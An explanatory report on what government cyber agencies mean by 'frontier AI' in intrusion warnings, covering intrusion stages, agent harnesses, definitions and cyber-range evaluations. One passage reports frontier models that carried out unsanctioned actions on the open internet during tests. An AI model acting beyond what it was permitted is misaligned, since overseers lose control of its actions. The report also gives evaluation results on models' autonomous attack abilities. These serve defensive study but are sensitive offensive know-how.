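# Frontier AI models in complex intrusion operations: what government cyber agencies mean

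## Background: cyber agencies, intrusions and AI agents

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Government cyber agencies, the public bodies that help defend a country's computer networks, now use the term in their warnings about intrusions, which are planned efforts to enter a network without permission to steal, spy or disrupt. On 22 June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies told company boards in a joint statement that they expected frontier models to transform attack and defence within months. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of current threats and how they may develop up to 2028.

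### The agencies and what they can see

Most of a national cyber agency's work is practical. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, for example, defends federal networks, advises the operators of banks and telephone companies, and leads the federal response when an attack succeeds, according to its *About the Cyber Centre*. New Zealand's NCSC also takes incident reports and protects the country's classified systems, according to *Mō mātou Who we are*. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that Britain's NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to 31 August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. These agencies therefore know a good deal about real break-ins at first hand, but only about those that a victim reports or somebody detects.

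Six bodies signed the June statement. The Five Eyes are an intelligence partnership of five countries, and the United States supplied two signatories.

| Country | Cyber agency | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre) | Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) |
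| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) |
| United States | Cyber Security Directorate | National Security Agency (NSA) |
| United States | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security |

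Five of the six agencies belong to signals intelligence services, which collect secrets from other people's electronic communications. The exception is CISA, which Congress set up inside the Department of Homeland Security in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. CISA describes itself as the operational lead for federal network security and the national coordinator for critical infrastructure.

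An intelligence service may have evidence that it cannot publish. The Australian Signals Directorate says in *What we do* that it intercepts foreign communications, including those about cyber threats, and runs offensive cyber operations abroad. Suppose an analyst in such a service learns from a hacking group's messages that the group relies on a certain AI model. Publishing the messages would warn the group that somebody is reading them, but the service can still publish its judgement without them.

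The *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* states that its judgements rest on both classified and unclassified reporting, and that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives as much justification as it can while protecting classified sources and methods. British assessors use a similar mix of classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. When the minister Pat McFadden presented an earlier NCSC forecast about AI in May 2025, he said "we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported.

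An agency's statement about AI may rest on better evidence than any university or newspaper has, so a lack of public proof does not make it unfounded. But an outside reader cannot tell whether it rests on an intercepted message or on published test results and informed opinion unless the agency explains which. Six signatures also do not amount to six independent assessments of the evidence. The GCSB says it is too small to collect intelligence on every threat to New Zealand and draws on its partners' intelligence. If one service shares a report with all the others, they may only be repeating it when they agree.

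### An intrusion, stage by stage

Pellow Freight is an invented company that runs 200 lorries. It has a website where customers book loads, a page where staff log in from home, a mail system, and a server that stores customer contracts. A criminal group wants to copy the contracts, lock the company's systems and demand money.

The group starts with reconnaissance, which means finding out what Pellow has and who works there. Much of this is public, such as the names of managers and the systems that can be reached from the open internet. Learning other facts takes some trickery. The Canadian assessment describes a real case from 2021, taken from a US indictment, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers sent emails containing tracking images to members of an international group of legislators critical of China's government. Opening the message sent details of the recipient's device and network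 to a server the hackers controlled. The hackers had not yet broken into anything, but they could use those details to target the recipient's home router.

The next stage is first entry. Pellow's booking site runs on software with a flaw that lets a stranger do something only staff should be able to do. Such a flaw is called a vulnerability, and an exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of it. When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it writes a patch, which is an update that removes the flaw. Once somebody installs the patch, Pellow is safe from that particular exploit. Pellow needs to update before attackers get in, because they can learn where to look from the same announcement. In its May 2025 forecast, the NCSC described the gap between disclosure and exploitation as already short and said it expected AI to shorten it further.

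A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no patch exists yet, usually because the maker does not know about it. The name means that the maker has had zero days to repair it. Even a diligent IT department cannot install a patch that does not exist, so Pellow has to rely on its other defences to limit the damage. Attackers do not need the skill to find a zero-day themselves. The Canadian assessment describes brokers who buy and sell exploits, with states among their customers.

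Most intrusions don't begin that way, though. According to NCSC figures reported by ITPro, 88% of incidents at large organisations began by one of four routes: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing (messages that trick someone into giving up a password or opening something harmful), misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote services. Phishing and misuse of valid accounts don't require a software flaw. If a Pellow dispatcher uses the same password at work and on a shopping site that has leaked it, the group can log in with that password.

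Suppose the group got in through the booking site. It now controls the website's account, which can read bookings and do little else. To get further, it needs higher privileges, which are the rights to install programs, read other people's files or switch off protections. It might find an administrator's password left in a file, or a second vulnerability in the machine itself. If it finds neither, it may have to get in another way.

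The group then moves from the web server to other machines, which specialists call lateral movement. The contracts are on a different server, and the group has no map of the network, so it must work out which machines exist, which of them are set up to trust the one it controls, and which accounts give access to them. What it can try on one machine depends on what it learned on another, and the steps tend not to follow the textbook order. The group may need to return to reconnaissance, now from inside the network, or gain privileges again on each new machine.

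The criminals then copy the contracts and lock the systems, which was their goal. A spy who had followed the same path would quietly read the mail and lock nothing. A state preparing for a conflict might only make sure it could return. If Pellow's defenders notice an intruder on the second or third machine, they may well be unable to tell which of the three they are dealing with.

Intruders work to stay hidden throughout an operation, although lists of stages often put this last. The group tries to make its activity look like that of ordinary staff, removes traces, and perhaps arranges a second way in, in case Pellow closes the first. For spies this can be most of the job. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reported in its assessment, which used information up to September 2024, that Chinese state hackers had compromised at least 20 networks of Canadian government agencies and departments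 over four years, and had kept their access to several government networks while they collected communications. It judged it very likely that those responsible had spent significant time and resources learning the networks. Learning a network this way takes patience and skill. Whether AI can now do it matters much more than whether AI can write a convincing phishing email, though both would count as "using AI in an intrusion".

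### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. On its own, it can only produce text, such as an answer to a question. It can write a command to check a server for outdated software, but a person has to run the command and bring back the result.

An agent removes the person from that step. A developer writes a program that gives the model tools, such as a command line, a web browser and somewhere to keep notes. The model produces a request to use a tool, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next request based on that result. This loop runs until the task is finished, a time or spending limit stops it, or a person steps in. The model can be the same one that answers questions in a chat window. The loop lets it act, find that the action failed,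 and try something else, which is roughly what the stages at Pellow Freight require of a human attacker.

How much the human still does varies widely. One intruder might ask a chatbot for advice at each stage and type every command by hand, while another might give an agent a company's name and an aim, then check on it after an hour. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security placed current practice somewhere between the two in its advisory of 21 November 2026, *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks*. It wrote that attacks are "not yet fully autonomous" because people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation, while machines do more of the work between those decisions.

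That advisory is about AI-enabled tools rather than the models they use. Such a tool is mainly the program surrounding a model, and the same program can often run with any of several models. An investigator who finds the tool on an attacker's server has useful evidence, but may still not know whether the model was one of the best in the world or a much weaker, cheap one.

Defenders can build agents too. *Cyber Shield comments*, in Professional Security, reports that the NCSC has proposed a national "Cyber Shield" in which "red" agents would look for weaknesses in systems and "blue" agents would defend them in real time. A red agent working on Pellow's network with Pellow's permission would do many of the same things as the criminals' agent.

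### Who runs the model

Training a model produces a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to any text. What the developer does with the weights matters a lot to attackers and to anyone who later wants to know what the attackers did.

Some developers keep a model's weights on computers they control and sell access to the model. Customers send requests to the provider, which runs the model and returns the answers. The provider can keep records, train the model to refuse certain requests, close an account, or withdraw the model. An attacker who uses such a service therefore leaves traces that the provider has reason to look for.

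Other developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's knowledge. No provider has an account to close or a record of the conversation, and a skilled user can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests. The developer also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes a similar case involving the source code of an attack tool it tracks. The tool's developer stopped publishing the code on 8 October 2026, but people had already copied it more than 12,000 times.

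One result is that the public record is lopsided, because providers can find misuse of their own services in their logs, but misuse of an open-weight model comes to light only if investigators find evidence on the victim's systems or the attacker's machines. "AI" in an account of an attack may also refer to an open-weight model some distance behind the frontier. Such an attack could be serious and still provide little evidence of what the most capable models have changed.

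### Which models, and what kind of claim

Official texts from 2026 use similar language for different kinds of events. In August the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, commented on "frontier AI models" that had carried out unsanctioned actions on the open internet. These incidents were tests that went wrong, with no hostile attacker involved. On 30 November the Canadian government announced that it had detected unauthorised activity in its own networks over several weeks. Officials wrote in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) that this "appears to be" the work of malicious actors with AI-enabled tools. They were describing an observed attack, but they were tentative about the use of AI and named no model.

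The Five Eyes statement of June forecasts what frontier AI models will do. Within a page, it also says that adversaries "are already using AI", a claim about the present that omits the word "frontier". A hurried reader could easily combine the two and conclude that the agencies had caught attackers using the most capable models. They may have, but those two sentences do not establish it. When an agency warns that frontier AI is changing intrusions, which models does it mean, and is it describing a test, an observed attack or a forecast?

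## How governments define frontier AI

Governments adopted "frontier AI" as a policy term in 2023, while Britain was preparing the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) briefing used it for highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Officials built on definitions that companies and civil society groups already had.

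The definition covers only general-purpose models. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the same summit, gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as the main examples. It left out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and DALL·E 3, which makes pictures, since each was very good at one job but could do little else. By the same logic, a program that could only break into networks would fall outside the definition, however well it did so. Officials acknowledged in the summit briefing that some narrow systems could also be dangerous, and that nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be.

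The word "today's" in the definition is ambiguous. If it means the day of publication, any model as good as the best of October 2023 will always count as frontier AI. If it means the day someone reads the definition, the term covers a small group of models that changes with every major release. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries 1 November* (2023) described the latest frontier systems as "GPT4 and equivalents", GPT-4 being OpenAI's best model at the time. On the first reading, a free model that equals GPT-4 still counts in 2026, while on the second, GPT-4 itself stopped counting long ago. The officials almost certainly intended the second reading, since they also promised to work out where the frontier was and where it might go next.

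### What the cyber agencies write

The term "frontier AI" became common in cyber agencies' public advice in April 2026. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working exploits. Two days later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice about "frontier" models without defining them. Other agencies defined the term. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 15 April, and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) on 23 April. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* also dates from that month, according to a reading list in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a bulletin from Canada's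 banking regulator, OSFI.

Australia later produced two descriptions. One is in the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), which advises federal departments. The other is in guidance for company boards that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published on 5 August. New Zealand also has a second description, in NCSC-NZ's quarterly bulletin article *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*.

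| Source | Date | Which models count |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | October 2023 | General-purpose models that equal or beat "today's most advanced models" |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | 15 April 2026 | "the most recent advanced AI models available" |
| NCSC-NZ, guidance | 23 April 2026 | "the most advanced models of AI software" |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | April 2026 | "the most recent, capable and advanced models available" |
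| NCSC-NZ, bulletin | 2026 | The latest models, which "excel in advanced reasoning and autonomous task execution" |
| Protective Security Policy Framework | 2026 | "the most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available" |
| Australian Signals Directorate | 5 August 2026 | Models with advanced reasoning, coding, language or multimodal abilities, "trained at scale using state-of-the-art techniques" |

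Most of these definitions are the British one without the "general-purpose" condition, and the Singaporean and Canadian wordings are nearly interchangeable. They all use the word "available" without specifying to whom. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's main example is Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Yet on the same page the Centre warns that people with little technical skill can use publicly available frontier models, and its *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions* describes frontier tools as "now publicly available". Those descriptions can be true of other frontier models, but they were not true of Mythos in April 2026. A reader who applied them to Mythos would have wrongly thought that criminals with little technical skill could use it.

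New Zealand's guidance shows that a skill reported for one frontier model may not extend to others. NCSC-NZ relayed Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview could produce working exploits, then noted that other frontier models could also find vulnerabilities but that using them to make an exploit was not automated.

The Australian descriptions of frontier AI are hard to reconcile. The advice to departments describes it as "an anticipated step change in capability". The guidance for boards says frontier models have been widely available since early 2023, which would include models of GPT-4's generation. The Australian Institute of Company Directors co-wrote that guidance, but its announcement a day later (AICD, 2026) described frontier AI as the most advanced generation of models. The guidance and the announcement therefore give directors different answers on whether a three-year-old model counts.

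### The joint statement and the American agencies

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' joint statement of 22 June, uses "frontier AI" twice without defining it. Two of the signatories then issued their own releases. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) referred readers to its April advisory, which defines the term by how new and capable the models are. NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) tied the risk to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale.

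The same six agencies did explain a related term, agentic AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, which introduces guidance that all six issued, describes agentic systems as agents that rely on language models to reason, plan, decide and act by themselves.

Neither CISA nor the NSA appears to have published its own definition of frontier AI, but both have given examples. On 8 September the two agencies and the FBI accused Chinese companies of copying abilities from American frontier models. MeriTalk reports that the models the agencies named as targets included variants of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each of those names covers a product family, which can include small, cheap models as well as the best one.

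The US may also have a much more exact definition that the public cannot read. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The joint statement came out 20 days into that period. If the agencies met their deadline, the threshold has existed since about 1 August.

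Another firm's summary, Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*, says the NSA leads the process in consultation with other agencies. It also says that developers take part voluntarily, that they may give trusted partners access up to 30 days before release, and that nobody needs a licence to build or distribute a model. The government can tell a participating developer whether a given model is above the threshold, but that doesn't help a hospital or a freight company reading the public warnings.

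### Rank, ability and training compute

These texts mix different tests for frontier AI. Most of the definitions in the table use a relative test, under which a model counts if it is among the best at the time, regardless of its absolute capabilities. This test is easy to write because it needs no technical threshold, but someone still has to decide how close to the best a model must be and which skills to compare, since a model may lead at mathematics but trail at finding flaws in code.

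Under an ability test, a model counts as frontier if it can do certain things, however it ranks against other models. The American order takes this approach. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) gives a public hint that the order's supporters worry about models that can find unknown vulnerabilities, generate working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input. Many models could pass such a test at once, or none, and a model that passes still counts after a better one comes out.

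A compute test ignores the finished model's behaviour and counts the arithmetic that went into training it. Three laws use one.

| Law | Training compute | Legal term | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier model | Since 1 January 2026 |
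| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier model | From 1 January 2027 |

A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. Engineers estimate the total for training a language model by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. Roughly two of the six operations are used to predict the next token, and the other four to calculate how to correct the parameters.

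Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The hypothetical model is above the European threshold and well below the American ones. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this model used a tenth of its parameters, its training compute would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, below all three thresholds, and it might still be very capable.

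The European law's criterion is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This is very close to the British wording of 2023. To make this relative definition usable, the law presumes that a model meets it if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer may argue against the presumption, and the European Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold.

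### Why a compute line suits a law

A company needs to know whether it has legal duties, preferably before it builds a model. A compute threshold makes this possible because developers plan large training runs months ahead and pay for the chips, so they can estimate the total number of operations in advance and keep records for regulators to inspect. Two people who count the operations honestly should get about the same answer. An ability test would have to wait for the finished model, and people could then argue about whether the testers had tried hard enough. A compute threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but wrongly including a model mainly creates paperwork, and legislators can change the threshold.

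The person at Pellow Freight, the invented lorry company, who reads an agency's warning cannot see how much compute went into training an attacker's model, and knowing would not help her much. She needs to know what the attacker can do to her network, and the attacker's abilities can improve a great deal while training compute stays the same.

One way to improve a model's performance is to let it work for longer. In an update on 30 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that Mythos kept improving as testers gave it more computing power during the task and had not levelled off when they stopped. The thresholds in the three laws are based on training operations, so computing power used during a task does not count towards them.

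A model can also gain ability through distillation, in which a developer trains it on the answers of a stronger model. The developer gets some of the stronger model's ability without repeating all of its training. The American agencies accused the Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale. If distillation works as well as the agencies fear, a model below a compute threshold can get much of its ability from one above it.

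The software around a model also affects what it can do, which is a problem for any definition based only on models. On 13 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published an update on "harnesses", its word for the programs that run models as agents. It judged that a good harness running mid-tier models can perform comparably to top-tier frontier models, citing results from CyberGym, a cyber security benchmark. The UK government had made a related point in 2023, when it listed better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning as cheap ways to improve a model after the expensive part of its training.

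The Australian claim is plausible, but its examples support it less than they may appear to. Microsoft's MDASH, the first harness on the list, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents across several *frontier* models. It is good evidence that harnesses help, but not that a company could swap in mid-tier models and get the same result. The update gives no CyberGym figures that would show how often such a swap works. Because harnesses help, two attackers with the same model may have very different abilities, so testers should report which harness they used.

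### Four models under three tests

Suppose an analyst wants to sort four models. The first is the newest closed general-purpose model from a leading developer, where "closed" means that the developer does not release the weights. The second is a leading open-weight model some months behind it. The third is GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyber security work. The fourth is the Claude model that attackers used in the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025. For the ability test, the analyst uses the committee's description: whether a model can find unknown flaws and build working exploits with little human help.

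| Model | Among the best now? | Finds flaws and builds exploits? | Above the compute lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest closed model | Yes | Very probably | Probably |
| Leading open-weight model | Not quite | Flaws yes, exploits less clear | Possibly below all three |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Only until stronger models overtake it | Probably | At least as much compute as GPT-5.5 |
| Claude model of 2025 | In 2025, not now | Probably not the exploits | Unpublished, but the same answer as in 2025 |

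Developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute, so several entries in the last column are informed guesses. Only the newest closed model is easy to classify, and it is probably what most readers picture when they see "frontier AI".

Open-weight models are the hardest to classify. A strictly relative definition of frontier AI excludes them when better models exist. But the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in April that researchers had already used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding vulnerabilities, and that defenders could no longer assume hostile actors would be many months behind. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) had predicted that open-source models would "almost certainly improve behind the Frontier". They may well still be behind, but by too little to reassure defenders.

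In May 2025, NCSC-UK forecast that most cyber threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and that only highly capable states would realise AI's full potential in advanced operations. If the analyst removes the open-weight model from the list because it ranks fifth, she may be excluding the one that Pellow will face.

The British definition requires a frontier model to be general-purpose, a condition that most cyber agencies dropped. GPT-5.5-Cyber starts from a general model and probably qualifies if it can still write a letter or solve an equation. A variant trained so narrowly that it lost those skills would fail the British test but be no less useful to an intruder. California's law avoids this question because it counts the computing power used for both a modified model's original training and its later fine-tuning.

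Whether the Claude model of 2025 counts as frontier depends on the date. "Attackers have used frontier AI" can be a fair description of that campaign if the speaker means frontier at the time, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean the best models of late 2026. The model is also hard to place in the ability column. According to New Zealand, even in April 2026 exploit-writing was not automated for frontier models other than Mythos, so the older model presumably fails the analyst's test. Attackers could still use it in a real espionage campaign because her test covers only one demanding skill, and spies can do a lot without it.

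### Checking a warning when the line moves

A sceptic can object that warnings about "frontier AI" are impossible to check because the term has no fixed membership. Suppose an agency warns in June that frontier AI will transform attacks within months, and in December an investigator finds that an open-weight model was used in a serious intrusion. The case does not count if "frontier" means the best models in December, but it might if the term covers any model as good as the best in June. An agency that never chose between these definitions can claim success either way, and after a year with few serious attacks it can say that the real frontier models have not arrived yet.

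The usual argument against a fixed definition is that it would soon become too broad to be useful, and Australia's guidance for boards shows how. The Australian Signals Directorate counted every model since early 2023 at or above GPT-4's level as frontier AI, then two paragraphs later had to write about "newer frontier AI models" to describe what was changing. Under that definition, a 2026 warning about frontier AI would cover a great many models that have been in ordinary use for years.

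The reply is right about fixed definitions, but that doesn't justify leaving a warning undated or unexplained. Readers can check a warning that uses a changing term if the agency dates it, names a few models the term covers at that time, and describes the ability that worries the agency. The Australian update of 30 April comes close. It names Mythos and GPT-5.5, describes what Mythos did in a test, and lists conditions under which Mythos struggled, so a reader could judge in a year whether it was right.

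The statement of 22 June 2026 names no models and sets no threshold. It most plausibly refers to the best general-purpose models available on that date and their immediate successors. Mythos is the most likely example, since Canada and New Zealand had both singled it out that spring. This reading is an inference from the signatories' other publications.

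## What makes an intrusion complex, and which model abilities matter

A complex intrusion, in the sense used here, takes many dependent steps across several systems, and the attacker must adapt to what they find. The group that went from Pellow Freight's booking site to the contracts server, for example, had to make many things work in order, on machines it had never seen. If someone instead logged in to Pellow's mail system with the dispatcher's leaked password and copied her mailbox, that would still be an intrusion, and Pellow could lose a customer over it, but it would take only one step.

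Official texts tend not to define a complex intrusion. The NCSC's May 2025 forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, refers to "advanced cyber operations", but its glossary doesn't define "advanced". In December 2026 the NCSC credited the best models with finding and executing a complex attack path, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Neither "advanced" nor "complex" describes how much damage an intrusion does, since a criminal with one administrator's password can ruin a company without doing anything complex.

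### Where the difficulty comes from

An intrusion's complexity depends more on how its steps depend on one another than on how many there are. A criminal who sends 10,000 phishing emails performs 10,000 actions, but if one email fails, the other 9,999 are as likely to work as before. On Pellow's network, an attacker who can't get beyond the web server never reaches the contracts, however well he would have handled the later steps.

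Unfamiliar systems also make an intrusion more complex. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where attacks harm nobody. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a newer range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route to compromise. Without a planted route, a solution isn't guaranteed to exist, so the attacker doesn't know whether a promising approach leads anywhere and has to decide when to give it up.

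Active defenders change the network while the attacker is working on it. They can close the account he is using or disconnect a machine, so his plan may be out of date within an hour. Zero Energy had automated protection software but no security team, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, therefore warned that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable team, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

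An attacker who needs to stay hidden has to give up many of the quickest methods. The fastest way to learn the layout of Pellow's network is to contact every machine at once, but no dispatcher's computer does that. To look like a dispatcher, he has to send fewer queries, wait longer and work with a less complete picture of the network.

Duration also makes an intrusion more complex. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to complete Zero Energy, while the Chinese state hackers in the Canadian assessment worked over four years. If defenders have a 1% chance each day of noticing an intruder, the intruder has about a 40% chance of lasting 90 days and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. For an even chance of lasting four years, the daily risk would have to be about 1 in 2,100. Intruders who stay that long also have to adapt to unrelated changes, such as new passwords and replaced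 servers, and keep track of what they did months earlier.

These difficulties don't always occur together. A ransomware gang may need dozens of steps over one weekend and not care who notices once it has locked the files. A spy with a single stolen password may read someone's mail for years and do little else. When an operation is called "complex", it therefore helps to ask which of these difficulties the attacker faced.

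### Thirty-two steps in a row

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Assume that an agent must succeed at every step, that each step is equally hard, and that success at one has no bearing on success at another. If the agent's reliability per step is p, its chance of finishing is p multiplied by itself 32 times:

- at 98% per step, 0.98³² ≈ 0.52, or about 52%
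- at 90% per step, 0.90³² ≈ 0.03, or about 3%

An agent that gets nine steps in ten right sounds competent, yet it would fail at the whole task about 97 times in 100.

By the same arithmetic, small improvements in reliability per step produce large increases in completed attacks. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one in 6 of 10. On the assumptions above, those results would imply about 96.3% and 98.4% reliability per step. Ten attempts are far too few to establish either rate, but an improvement of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the number of completed attacks.

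Real agents can usually retry a failed step. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each try, two tries will both fail only 1% of the time. The table gives the chance of completing all 32 steps, still assuming that every try is independent.

| Reliability per try | One try per step | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
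| 98% | 52% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

So an agent that notices its errors and tries again can finish even if it is much less reliable at each step, provided it keeps its progress. If the 90% agent had to start over after every failure, it would have only about a 10% chance of finishing within three attempts.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption of independence. A retry helps when the agent made a slip, such as mistyping a command or misreading a result, but does little when the agent lacks the skill that the step requires. Results on Zero Energy look more like a difference in skill. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If success at each step had been a matter of independent chance, the results would probably have been more mixed, like those of Mythos on the earlier range. It seems more likely that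 the network contained obstacles that the Astra models could overcome and Sol could not, although results from three models on one range are too few to be sure.

Alternative routes help with such obstacles. If a model can get past a certain barrier on only 40% of networks, it can't succeed on more than 40% of them, however often it retries the other steps. If a second, unrelated route around the barrier also works on 40% of networks, the limit rises to 64%. A large, untidy company probably offers more alternative routes than a small test range, which is one reason a test could underestimate a model.

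Defenders can make retries risky by monitoring for intrusions. If each action carries a 2% risk of raising an alarm, an agent that needs 32 actions has a 52% chance of going unnoticed, by the same calculation as before. A clumsier agent that needs 64 actions for the same work has only a 27% chance. Without monitoring, the two agents would do equally well apart from the time they take.

### Which abilities help, and where models were weak

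In May 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to research victims, find flaws and write exploits, trick people into giving access (social engineering), write basic malware and process stolen data. The agency's annual report of November 2026 names several of the same uses, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. An attacker loses much more from a model's mistakes in some of these tasks than in others.

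| Ability | What it gives an attacker | What a mistake usually costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Knowledge of the target's people and systems | Wasted effort |
| Social engineering | A way in through a person | One lost target, or a suspicious employee |
| Finding vulnerabilities | A possible way in through software | Computing time |
| Writing exploit code | Use of a flaw that somebody has found | Little in rehearsal, perhaps an alarm on a live system |
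| Sorting stolen data | The valuable files among the dull ones | A missed document |
| Planning and recovery | A connection between all the other steps | Possibly the whole operation |

Reconnaissance from outside a network is mostly reading, which language models do quickly and in many languages. From public documents that would take a person days to read, a model can identify the manager who approves payments at the target company. But public documents go out of date, and a model can present a guess as a fact. An attacker who relies on that guess may spend a week pursuing a server the company no longer owns. Reconnaissance from inside is harder because the agent has to act on the network to learn about it, and each action may expose it to detection.

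In social engineering, a model can write a fluent, personal message to each of 500 employees, without the clumsy spelling that used to give many such messages away. It is less clear how well a model could deceive one wary accountant over several weeks. Zero Energy had no real users, so the Astra models' success there does not show how well they can deceive people.

In 2025, the NCSC expected the most significant development to be in finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them, and models did improve a great deal at both. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported that the model had an average success rate of 100% on the company's individual tasks of this kind, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation records no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets".

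AISI also describes Zero Energy as a hardened network, and the same model, GPT-6 Astra, solved it. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because AISI's network had one group of Windows protections switched off and lacked the newest security updates. It could be well defended by ordinary standards and still fall short of whatever Irregular meant by "fully". Someone who reads only one of the two reports could badly misjudge the model.

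Writing exploits for new flaws was another weakness. OpenAI announced that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 39.0% on a version that used vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym. The result on recent vulnerabilities is a better guide to how a model would handle unfamiliar ones, because the model has had less chance to learn about recent flaws in training. A score of 39% is still no reassurance to Pellow, because an attacker needs only one exploit that works and can discard the failures.

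Sorting stolen data gets less attention, perhaps because the defenders have already lost by that stage. Suppose the group copies 300,000 documents from Pellow. A person reading one document a minute would need 5,000 hours, or well over two years of full-time work. Many copies of a model could read them all within a day and pick out the contracts that Pellow would pay most to keep private. They would misjudge some documents, which would hardly matter to a thief who needs only the best 50 but would matter more to a spy looking for one sentence.

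Planning and recovery from errors changed the most. In January 2024, the NCSC forecast that AI would make lateral movement and exploit development more efficient, but that these would "continue to rely on human expertise" in the near term, as quoted in Industrial Cyber's *UK NCSC report warns of increased ransomware threat with rise of AI*. By December 2026, AISI had watched models do much of this work unaided. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the services they met, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and repaired their own tools when these broke. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Human specialists work in roughly the same way when no standard method applies, and this behaviour allows the retries and alternative routes in the calculation.

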